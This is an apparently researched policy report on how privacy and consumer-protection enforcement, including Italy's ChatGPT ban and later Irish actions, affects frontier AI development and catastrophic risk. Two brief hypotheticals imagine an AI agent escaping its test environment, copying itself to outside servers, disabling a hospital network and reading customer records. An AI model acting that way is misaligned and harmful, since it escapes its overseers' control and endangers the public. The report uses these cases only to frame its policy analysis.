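# Privacy and consumer-protection enforcement against frontier AI developers, and its effect on safety

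## What can privacy and consumer-protection authorities do to an AI developer?

Since 2023, privacy regulators, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the attorneys general of several US states have investigated, fined or sued companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has faced many of these actions. The authorities rely on privacy law, which governs what a company may do with information about people, and consumer-protection law, which forbids businesses to mislead consumers or cause them unjustified harm. Both bodies of law predate frontier models and deal mostly with wrongs to individuals.

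Much of the worry about frontier models is instead about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a mass scale, for instance through AI-aided weapons or loss of human control over AI systems. Legislators did not write privacy or consumer-protection law with that risk in mind. Enforcement could still affect it by changing how developers train, test or release their models, or could merely lead them to add a notice and an age check to a chatbot. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI, but in November California used consumer-protection and nuisance law against OpenAI's internal testing, which consumers do not see.

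### What European privacy law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers the "processing" of personal data, which means almost anything one can do with information about an identifiable person. Its duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data. Because web pages are full of names, a developer that scrapes the web to train a model is processing personal data long before it has any users. This gives privacy regulators authority over training.

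A developer's basic duty is to have a legal basis for processing personal data. Article 6, which Luxembourg's data protection authority reproduces in CNPD's *CHAPTER II*, lists six, including consent, the performance of a contract and "legitimate interests". Consent is impractical for a developer that collects billions of web pages, because it can't ask everyone named on them, so developers have tended to claim a legitimate interest instead. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board of European privacy regulators, assesses that claim in three steps. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real (building a chatbot can qualify). Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same end. Third, the rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the interest, which depends partly on whether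 those people could reasonably expect such a use. A developer can strengthen its case by, for example, skipping websites that object to scraping or keeping an opt-out list.

The duties may also apply to the finished model. The EDPB treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. If a model passes that test, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the developer broke the law in training it.

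EU lawmakers may soon make it easier for AI developers to claim a legal basis for processing personal data. The member states agreed their position on a package of changes to digital law on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new article would expressly allow companies to process personal data for developing and running AI on the basis of legitimate interest. This would write a contested practice into law. The change has not yet been adopted, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission had also proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which would have reduced the GDPR's reach, but the member states kept the existing one.

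The remaining duties affect the product more than the training run. A company must be transparent, which in practice means giving people a privacy notice that explains what it does with their data. It must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. This is difficult when a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, because there may be no stored entry to correct. The company must also notify the regulator of a personal data breach. If it relies on a child's consent, the child must be at least 16 (member states can lower this to 13) or a parent must agree, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's account of the OpenAI case, adds that the Italian regulator based its complaint about missing age checks on the GDPR's broader duties to build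 compliance into a service.

The company also has a duty of accountability, which means it must be able to show that it complies with all of these requirements. A regulator can therefore begin by asking for the paperwork.

### What a European regulator can order

Each EU country has at least one data protection authority, a public body that enforces privacy law; Italy's is called the Garante. Article 58, in CNPD's *CHAPTER VI*, gives every authority the same powers. An authority can demand information, carry out audits, and access premises and data-processing equipment. It can also warn a company that planned processing is likely to break the law, reprimand it, order it to comply by a deadline, order it to erase data, or limit its processing temporarily or permanently, up to an outright ban.

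A ban is the most serious of these measures for a frontier developer, because training sets almost always contain personal data that are hard to remove. A ban on training with such data would come close to an order to stop training. The EDPB also accepts that an authority might order the deletion of a whole dataset or of the model itself. But any measure has to be proportionate, and the EDPB suggests weighing the risk to the people in the data, the gravity of the infringement, the feasibility of the remedy and the volume of data, but not the danger the model might pose to everyone else.

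Article 83, in CNPD's *CHAPTER VIII*, sets two tiers of fines. The lower tier covers failures such as those over breach notification or children's consent, and has a maximum of €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The upper tier covers violations of the basic principles, lack of a legal basis, and disobeying an authority's order, and has a maximum of €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher. In both tiers, the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million in the upper tier. Actual fines can be far lower, and Italy fined OpenAI €15 million.

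Which authority can act has also proved decisive. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. Other authorities can still handle cases that affect people only in their own country, take provisional measures in an emergency, and act if the lead authority declines a case. The rule does not cover companies with no EU establishment, so any national authority may pursue them.

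OpenAI moved from the second position to the first while Italy's case was under way. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment in February 2024, and the Garante issued its fine that November. According to ADVANT Nctm, the Court of Rome annulled the order solely because the Garante had not yet taken a final decision when OpenAI's status changed, and so should have sent the file to Ireland, even for infringements that had already ended. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Developers that choose where to establish themselves in the EU therefore also choose their regulator, and they can do so after an investigation has started.

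### What US consumer-protection law allows

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In its overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. This definition can cover statements about safety. If a developer falsely tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, the FTC could try to show that the claim mattered to them. A statement that no consumer reads or relies on is harder to fit within the definition.

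A practice can be unfair without any false statement. It must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is hard to say whether this could cover a disaster that has not happened. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms", but a footnote accepts "a significant risk of concrete harm" as substantial. Its example of an unwarranted safety risk is a company that distributed free razor blades in a way that let small children get them. A developer would answer that an AI-assisted plague is conjecture, unlike the known hazard of a razor blade. It could also point out that the agency treats reduced incentives to innovate as a drawback of a remedy, and that it once rejected a petition for a rule on aerosol propellants because bodies with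 more expertise were studying the subject.

The FTC's tools differ considerably in force. A civil investigative demand requires the recipient to provide documents, testimony or written answers before any lawsuit. It does not require changes to a product, and the investigation is normally secret. The recipient can ask the Commission to narrow or drop the demand, and the agency must go to court to enforce it. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. The FTC can seek one where a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so it can act before anyone is harmed. A consent order is a settlement with binding terms, which the company accepts without admitting liability.

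The FTC cannot obtain civil penalties for a first violation of section 5, as Gesser, Rubin and Gressel explain in a law-firm commentary on a 2022 settlement, though it can under some other statutes, including the one on children's online privacy. A Supreme Court ruling also ended the agency's main way of recovering money through an injunction suit. But most cases end in a consent order, and a company that breaks one owes a penalty for each violation. Settlement terms can also exceed what a court would have imposed. Gesser and colleagues describe several settlements that required companies to delete algorithms built on wrongly obtained data, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement.

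State attorneys general can enforce their states' laws against unfair or deceptive practices without waiting for the federal government to act. Florida, for example, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the US privacy advocacy group EPIC, the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to comply with Florida's deceptive-practices statute, stop presenting ChatGPT as safe, and limit its collection of minors' data. The state also wants the court to find a public nuisance, an older legal doctrine that covers interference with rights the public shares.

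### How enforcement could bear on catastrophic risk

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a usable definition of the harm in question. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The risk may come from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so an unreleased model can count. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, contrasts this with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

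For example, a model might guide a person with little training through making and releasing a pathogen, including the steps where amateurs usually fail. Or an AI agent being tested inside a company might escape its test environment, copy itself to outside servers and disable a hospital network before anyone could shut it down.

Suppose a state sues Tarn, an invented developer, after a teenager comes to harm, and Tarn adds parental controls and an age check to its chatbot. These consumer-facing changes alter what users see or can do, and they may well save lives. But the underlying model is the same, and its successor is still in training on the same schedule, so an AI-assisted pathogen or a runaway agent is no less likely.

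There are four ways in which enforcement might do more.

- It could stop or delay training or release. A privacy regulator bans Tarn from training on Europeans' data, Tarn cannot filter them out, and its next model starts training four months late.
- It could force better safeguards on internal work. A Tarn agent breaks out during a test and reads customer records, and the resulting consent order requires isolated test systems and regular outside inspection.
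- It could bring hidden information to outsiders. Investigators obtain internal results showing that a Tarn model gave useful help with a pathogen, and the results appear in a public complaint. (While they sit in a confidential file, only the authority knows.)
- It could change a developer's incentives. A rival pays heavily for claiming to follow its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they trigger, while it skipped the tests. Tarn, which nobody has sued, hires more testers.

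The first two are development constraints, meaning that they change whether, when or how a company trains, tests or releases a model. Disclosure and incentives matter if they lead to such a change, or if they help outsiders prepare for a danger. But a development constraint can still be irrelevant to safety. If Tarn removes home addresses from its training data, it has changed how it trains the model, but the model can still provide as much information about pathogens as before.

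### What would show that an action caused a change?

Companies change their products all the time, so timing alone is weak evidence that an investigation caused a change. The evidence is stronger if the change came days after an order and matches its terms, and much weaker if the company had announced the same feature months earlier.

The company's stated reason is useful evidence but not fully reliable. A firm that wants to look responsible will present a forced change as its own idea, and one that wants looser rules may blame a regulator for a delay that had technical causes. An internal document or sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a blog post. Private lawsuits, bad press, a competitor's launch, a shortage of computing power, or a new statute that requires something similar, such as SB 53, could also explain the change or delay. When several of these pushed the same way, it is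 usually fair to conclude that the regulator's action contributed by an unknown amount.

It also matters whether the change lasted and whether it spread beyond one country. Suppose Tarn holds back a model in Europe for six weeks while Americans use it from the first day. The regulator has probably delayed the European launch, but the model is already in use, and if the danger is a pathogen or an escaped agent, the place of launch makes little difference. When an order lapses or a court annuls it, the company's response helps show why it made the change. If it promptly reverts, it was almost certainly acting because of the order. If it keeps the change, it has either got used to it or wanted it anyway, and distinguishing the two requires evidence from before the regulator got involved.

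## What did Italy's suspension of ChatGPT change?

On 20 March 2023, an error in OpenAI's code, not an attack, showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other users' conversations instead of their own. Over nine hours, the error sent some questions and answers to the wrong accounts. It may also have shown strangers the names, email addresses and partial card details of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The error affected about 1.2% of the subscribers active in those hours, including up to 440 in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the Italian regulator's case. OpenAI fixed the error the same day. It notified the Irish data protection authority on 23 March and the affected users on 24 March, but not the Garante, which learned of the breach from the press.

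On 30 March the Garante's president used an urgency procedure to temporarily limit OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy. The breach had drawn the regulator's attention, but its main complaints were that OpenAI had not properly told people it used their data and had shown no legal basis for training on it. The regulator also complained that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and that children could sign up without any age check.

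Read literally, the order's ban on processing Italians' data extended well beyond the chatbot. It might have raised the question of whether OpenAI could keep using its models at all, because they had been trained on web pages that included information about Italians. The Garante's later orders did not address this. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records. The same models remained available elsewhere. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

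### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April, and OpenAI then asked the Garante to lift the limit. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend it on nine conditions, set out in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April, before the service could return, and the other two by later deadlines.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did | What this affected |
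|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it trains on their data | Added a training notice to its privacy policy and help pages | Service only |
| 2. Let non-users object to the use of their data for training and for running the service | Put up an online form for people in Europe to object or ask for deletion | Data for future training, one person at a time |
| 3. Let people correct false output about themselves, or have the data erased if correction is impossible | Took requests by email and through the same form | Mostly output; sometimes the model, through further training |
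| 4. Show the privacy notice before sign-up, and to existing users when they return | Put links on the home, login and sign-up pages, and showed returning users a window with links | Service only |
| 5. Stop relying on the contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | Named legitimate interest as the basis | Legal documents; training could continue |
| 6. Give users an easy way to keep their chats out of training | Linked an opt-out form from its terms, privacy policy and help pages | Data for future training, one user at a time |
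| 7. Add an age gate that turns away anyone who gives an age under 18 | Asked new users for a date of birth, refused under-13s, and let 13- to 17-year-olds in if they confirmed a parent's consent | Service only |
| 8. Plan real age verification by 31 May and start it by 30 September | Hired Yoti, a British age-checking company, in September, for users in Italy | Service only, in Italy |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed in advance | Gave a newspaper interview, bought space in two papers and made a web page, without prior agreement | Neither model nor service |

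ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline. OpenAI said it had "met or clarified" the Garante's concerns, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). "Clarified" is accurate, since some of what the Garante wanted already existed and OpenAI had not fully met at least one condition. The seventh condition would have kept out everyone who said they were under 18, but OpenAI let in teenagers who ticked a box about their parents, and the Garante still allowed the service to resume.

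Most of these changes were consumer-facing. The opt-outs come closest to constraining development, because they affect what goes into training. But the opt-out for users was not new. OpenAI told the Garante that users had been able to keep their chats out of training since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, at first by writing to customer support and, from February 2023, through an online form. The Italian order made this option easier to find.

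The right to object for people who had never used ChatGPT was new. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it initially had no system for handling these objections and adopted one after the Garante intervened. This is good evidence that the intervention caused the change, since OpenAI had nothing to gain by conceding it. When OpenAI accepts a deletion request, it stops ChatGPT from giving out the information and filters it from the training data of future models, but it does not change models already trained on it. OpenAI argued that information should count as "dematerialised" once the text has been converted into the numerical units used for training.

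Even many such requests would hardly change what a model can do. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for the first and largest training stage came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It also said it could not exclude personal information from the outset, because a model needs it to learn how language works and to answer questions. The Garante did not order OpenAI to try to exclude it. After the service returned, OpenAI planned to keep processing personal data for training, according to MLex's *OpenAI's ChatGPT unblocked in Italy after transparency, rights pledges* (2023).

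There is only weak evidence of a deeper effect. OpenAI said at the hearing that the Garante's guidance had helped it improve data protection in how its models work, and the Garante counted limits on personal data in training as a reason to reduce the fine. But OpenAI was asking for leniency at the time, and it had put some of those limits in place for GPT-3, years before the order. The company also described its safety work to the Garante, including filters on harmful training data and a pre-release trial of GPT-4 in which outside experts tried to provoke dangerous answers. It offered this work as proof that it had been protecting users, including children, before the Garante stepped in. None of the nine conditions required testing for dangerous capabilities or governed when OpenAI could release its next model.

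The age checks are the clearest sign of what the Garante could make OpenAI do. OpenAI hired Yoti in September 2023 to verify users' ages in Italy alone, and in its written defence the following March it argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required such checks. If OpenAI had wanted the checks for its own reasons, it would probably have introduced them elsewhere too. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI did extend other changes across Europe. OpenAI had good reason to, because any European authority could then have followed Italy's example, and the EDPB had set up a task force on ChatGPT on 13 April 2023. OpenAI later said that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and faced questions from many privacy authorities at once.

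### What four weeks without ChatGPT did to users and firms

The ban cut off Italy's access to ChatGPT overnight, while neighbouring countries kept theirs. Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event sorted people into groups roughly as a researcher would.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to measure the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italian output after the ban with the change elsewhere over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, controls for anything that affected all the countries alike. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

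Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were getting around the block. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries whose figures had tracked Italy's before the ban. Google searches for circumvention tools rose significantly in Italy, as did use of Tor, software that hides where a person is connecting from. The researchers conclude that users adapted quickly but lost some time doing so.

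The 50% figure is not a safe estimate of how much the ban reduced output. A fall of half is very large for the loss of a four-month-old tool, and two days is a very short window. GitHub also records when programmers upload code, which may not be when they write it. In a later paper with a bigger sample, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured its quality. They found that less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

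Investors also seem to have taken the ban seriously. Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared the share prices of Italian companies that were more and less exposed to generative AI. The more exposed companies did about 9% worse during the ban, and the effect was stronger among small and young firms. This too looks like a large effect for a few weeks without a chatbot that people could still reach with a little effort. Shareholders may have feared a longer ban, or stricter Italian regulation of AI in general. Something else that month may also have hurt the same kinds of company, and a comparison within one country can't easily rule that out.

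These studies measure what Italian programmers uploaded and what investors paid for shares in other companies, not OpenAI's development work. OpenAI had no listed shares then, and its researchers in California could use its models throughout. Finding out whether the ban delayed a training run or took engineers off safety work would require OpenAI's records or testimony from its staff. The rise in circumvention does matter for catastrophic risk, because if ordinary users could get round a national block within days, someone looking for help with a weapon could too.

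### The fine

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT came back. It opened formal proceedings in January 2024, decided the case on 2 November and announced the result on 20 December (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*).

The Garante found five infringements. It fined OpenAI €9 million for three of them, which it grouped together because they arose from the same conduct.

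- OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT.
- Its privacy policy was in English only and did not tell people about training.
- It had no way of checking users' ages.

The Garante added €320,000 for the failure to notify it of the breach. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for OpenAI's 2023 information campaign. OpenAI had run the campaign without agreeing its content with the Garante, which also thought it too brief to reach the Italian public. OpenAI replied that it had no marketing department at the time and had misunderstood the order.

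The €15 million fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of roughly €948 million. The upper tier of GDPR fines would have allowed up to about €38 million for a single infringement. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet to tell Italians how OpenAI trains its models and how to object. It ordered no further changes to the product, saying it had already dealt with those in April 2023.

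The finding on legal basis concerned what OpenAI had documented and when, not the way it trains its models. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI began writing up its legal assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. It argued that ChatGPT had started as a research preview, and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans had discovered it and begun to use it as a service. The Garante answered that a free website open to the world is an offer to Europeans from the first day. It also rejected the argument that OpenAI had informed the public through some 170 posts and research papers, since ordinary people had no reason to look for them.

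The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training on people's data at all, which is a much bigger question for a developer. By then the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The Garante accepted that this gave Ireland the lead on continuing infringements, and it sent Ireland both the question of legitimate interest and its complaint about false information. It kept only the infringements it regarded as finished before 15 February 2024, the date of the Irish recognition.

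### The annulment

OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome on ten grounds. Under Italian law, the appeal automatically suspended the media campaign. On 21 March 2025, the court also suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI supplied a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million within 60 days. OpenAI supplied the guarantee that May.

On 18 March 2026, a single judge annulled the whole decision. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), addresses only whether the Garante still had the power to decide the case in November 2024. Under the one-stop-shop rule, the country where a company is established takes the lead in cross-border cases like this one. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the investigation began but acquired one before it ended, and the GDPR does not say what should happen then.

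The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion about this situation. Such opinions do not bind courts, but the judge treated this one as authoritative. Under the opinion, if a company sets up its main or only EU establishment before a final decision in a pending case, the authority handling the case must transfer it to the authority in the country of the new establishment. The Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024, but Ireland's recognition came that February and the fine only in November, so the court held that the Garante should have transferred the case.

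The Garante had two replies. The first was its distinction between finished and continuing infringements, which it based on the EDPB's remark that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing ones. The judge said that "mainly" does not mean "only". A practical objection to the distinction seems stronger. To know which authority was competent, a court would first have to judge the substance of the case, deciding what kind of infringement had taken place and whether it was over. One investigation could also end up split between two countries, as had happened here.

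The Garante's second reply was that the law in force at the time of an infringement should govern it, and that there was no lead authority in 2022 and early 2023. The judge answered that OpenAI's new establishment in Ireland was a change in the facts, not in the law.

The judge then found that none of the exceptions that let a national authority act on its own applied. The case did not concern Italy alone, the November decision was not an urgent provisional measure, and Ireland had not declined to take the case. Other European authorities had opened cases against OpenAI over the same conduct and sent their files to Ireland. Two earlier rulings by Italy's highest court did not help the Garante either, because both involved a company or a stable operation in Italy, and OpenAI had neither.

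The court did not examine the other nine grounds, which included every argument about whether OpenAI had broken the law. Wilson Sonsini, one of the law firms that represented OpenAI, announced that it had prevailed and that the court had annulled the decision "in its entirety". This is accurate, but the court did not find that OpenAI's conduct was lawful. The judge made each side bear its own costs because the questions were new and the case was decided on competence alone. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged infringements.

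The dates only partly support the view that OpenAI went to Ireland to escape the Garante. OpenAI founded the Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach but six days before the Italian order, and it told the Garante that it had been preparing the move before the breach. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, notes that the court made no finding about intent. Irish recognition came at a convenient time, 20 days after the Garante opened formal proceedings. But the Garante knew from then on that its competence was in doubt, and it took another nine months to reach a decision.

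The Garante does not appear to have appealed. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) listed no appeal in its timeline of the case as of November 2026, though the timeline could have missed one. The Garante has removed the 2024 decision from its website, and a notice there describes the removal as temporary.

### What outlasted the fine

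The court annulled only the November 2024 decision. OpenAI had not asked it to rule on the emergency order or the nine conditions, which had already had their effect long before the judgment. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) harshly criticizes the outcome of European enforcement against generative AI ("One Fine, Zero Survivors"). But it credits the 2023 ban with considerable practical effects, since OpenAI added a privacy notice, a training opt-out and age verification within weeks.

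That gives the ban slightly too much credit. Users could already opt out before it, and the age check added within weeks only asked for a date of birth, with actual verification following in September. The broader point still holds, because a four-week emergency order changed the product, while 18 months of further investigation led to a fine that OpenAI never had to pay. The changes also lasted at least a year. In April 2024, OpenAI said the measures it had adopted after the Garante's intervention were now part of how the company was organised.

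The Garante could act quickly in 2023 because OpenAI had no EU establishment and 1.8 million Italians were using ChatGPT every month. Now that OpenAI is established in Ireland, the Garante would have to show that a case was urgent and could take only provisional measures. It has continued to block chatbots, however. Its ban on DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor of ChatGPT, was still in force when the Court of Rome ruled, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

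## What have other privacy regulators achieved?

Days before Italy's order, on 27 March 2023, the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik wrote to OpenAI about a biography of him that ChatGPT had produced. It gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers and credited him with several others that he had not written. Citing the GDPR, he asked for a correction and for all the information the company held about him. According to *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (Olejnik, 2023), OpenAI first told him that it had met his request by blocking ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. In April it wrote that it could not change the false text, and offered to stop ChatGPT from producing his name. The emails continued until June, and he never got a full answer about where his data came from.

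That August he complained to UODO, Poland's data protection authority. He asked it to open proceedings and to make OpenAI disclose and correct his data. He also wanted the company to hand over its data protection impact assessment, in which a company must examine risky uses of personal data before it begins them. According to UODO, he also objected that OpenAI had acquired his data in 2021 without informing him. That objection concerns training more directly than the false biography does. If UODO upheld it, a developer might have to inform everyone named in its training data, or show that this would take disproportionate effort, which the GDPR accepts as an excuse.

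### Why a language model is hard to correct

A shop can correct a customer's birthday by editing their record, but a language model has no such record. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model becomes good at predicting the next word in a piece of text. Whatever the model has learned about a person is somewhere in those numbers, mixed with everything else. If a user asks for the birthday of someone little known, the model will often produce a date anyway, because a date usually follows such a question. That date may match nothing in the training data. Deleting web pages about the person would not remove the error, and might make it more likely, since the next model would have less information about the person to learn from.

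Developers have partial remedies. They can filter the output, as OpenAI offered to do for Olejnik, but a filter that blocks a name also blocks all true information about that person and anyone who shares the name. They can train the model further on the right answer, though the fix may fail when a user rewords the question. They can let the chatbot search the web before it answers. Training a new model without the person's data costs far too much for one complainant, and the new model might still produce wrong answers about them.

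Some researchers are working on "machine unlearning", the removal of particular information from a trained model. In *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity*, Olejnik accepts that no such tool may be available yet, but asks whether anyone in the industry is trying to build one. A method that could reliably remove one man's birthday from a model might also remove instructions for growing a pathogen. Privacy law would have contributed something to reducing catastrophic risk if a regulator had pushed OpenAI to develop such a method, but none appears to have done so.

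### The complaints from noyb

The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, has made the most demanding argument about accuracy. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Schrems confirmed to Fortune that he was the public figure (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). OpenAI told him that it could not correct the date, and that it could filter answers about him only by blocking all information about him.

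In noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), one of the group's lawyers argues that a company may not use a system to generate data about individuals if the results are not accurate. Every language model sometimes makes things up, so a regulator that fully accepted this argument would have to stop chatbots from discussing real people, at least until the technology improved. noyb's actual requests were milder. It asked the regulator to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate, order the company to answer Schrems's request for his data and comply with the GDPR, and impose a fine.

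In the second case, a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children, had tried to murder a third and was serving 21 years in prison. It got his home town and the number and gender of his children right, which made the story more believable. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) announced a complaint to the regulator in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. This time noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it stopped producing inaccurate results. A fine-tuning order would have applied to the model itself as well as the website.

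OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT to search the web when users asked who someone was, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. But noyb replied that the false information might still be inside the system, partly because OpenAI trains on users' conversations by default, and that nobody could be sure of removing it without retraining the whole model. This is a fair legal point, since the GDPR covers data a company holds as well as data it shows to people. But the model may have invented the story on the spot, so it is less clear what OpenAI would have to delete.

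None of the three complaints appears to have led to a public decision. In May 2025 the head of UODO said a ruling on ChatGPT would come within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*), but none seems to have followed. When noyb filed the Austrian complaint, it expected the case to go through the EU's cooperation procedure, which would now probably send it to the Irish regulator.

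Both complainants had tried to keep their cases away from the Irish regulator. Olejnik relied on a 2019 decision against Google, in which the French regulator found that it could act itself because Google's Irish company did not decide how Google used people's data. In its Norwegian complaint, noyb (2025) argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was probably "just a pro forma office", in a shared building that offers cheap space to new businesses. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI develops its models in the United States, but the Irish regulator had recognised the subsidiary a year earlier.

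### A taskforce without decisions

In 2023, Spain's regulator and several German states opened investigations into OpenAI, and France received at least five complaints. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, which coordinated the national cases, could not impose fines, and its May 2024 report offered only "preliminary views" while the investigations continued. According to a footnote in the report, authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing infringements to the new lead authority, which by then was Ireland's.

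As of March 2026, no authority except Italy's had published a final decision on the months when ChatGPT launched. Shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of another country's authority said on a call that its own decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently. Cross-Border Data Forum describes what happened next as "nothing", and that decision had still not appeared by March 2026.

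European regulators may never rule on what OpenAI did before it had an Irish establishment. Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whose analysis PPC Land summarises, point out that the Court of Rome took the case away from Italy without holding that Ireland could judge that period. If Ireland lacks power over it too, no European regulator can rule on it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) does not appear to be moving quickly. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it announced three new inquiries in 2025, into a children's hospital, TikTok and X, but none into OpenAI.

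### Posts that Meta and X held back from training

The DPC has had more effect on training data. In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram across the EU and its close neighbours. After intensive talks with the DPC, Meta agreed in June to pause the plan. During the pause, the DPC asked the EDPB for a Europe-wide opinion on AI models, which the EDPB issued in December. Meta went ahead with the plan in May 2025.

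Meta therefore went without this material for nearly a year. This is a clear case of a regulator changing what a developer could train on, since Meta had announced its plan and stopped when its lead regulator objected. It is less clear how much the regulator won in the end. Meta returned with clearer notices, better ways to object, and measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' outputs. Cross-Border Data Forum judges that these conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal. That seems generous, because Meta now trains on Europeans' public posts, as it had wanted to.

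The technical safeguards count as development constraints because they change how Meta prepares its data and runs its models. They protect the people whose information is in the data, but they don't address misuse or loss of control. The pause also left Meta free to train on other data.

X did not stop as readily, and in August 2024 the DPC made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to halt the use of EU users' public posts for training Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. No lead authority had used such powers against an AI developer before. The case ended in September, after X agreed to suspend the processing permanently. This was impressively fast compared with the Italian investigation. But because the case ended in an undertaking rather than a judgment, other companies did not learn whether training on public posts is lawful.

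The DPC took up that question in April 2025, when it opened a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to develop the Grok models. It is examining whether X had a legal basis for using the posts, told people enough about it, and could reuse the posts for a new purpose. At the end of 2025, after several rounds of questions, the DPC was still gathering information. Before it can finish, it must share a draft decision with the other European authorities concerned. If it does not accept their objections, the dispute goes to the EDPB.

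Grok caused a scandal in January 2026 when users discovered that it would turn ordinary photos of real people into sexualised images, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). The 2025 inquiry, however, is about where Grok's training data came from, so X could win or lose it without anyone testing what Grok will generate for users.

### Private messages and AI agents

The newest cases involve AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and often need access to the user's accounts. If Anna lets an agent read her inbox, it will also read Ben's messages to her, and Ben does not know the agent exists. If the developer then trains on those messages, Ben's writing becomes training data even though he never used the product.

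In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* describes the halt as provisional.

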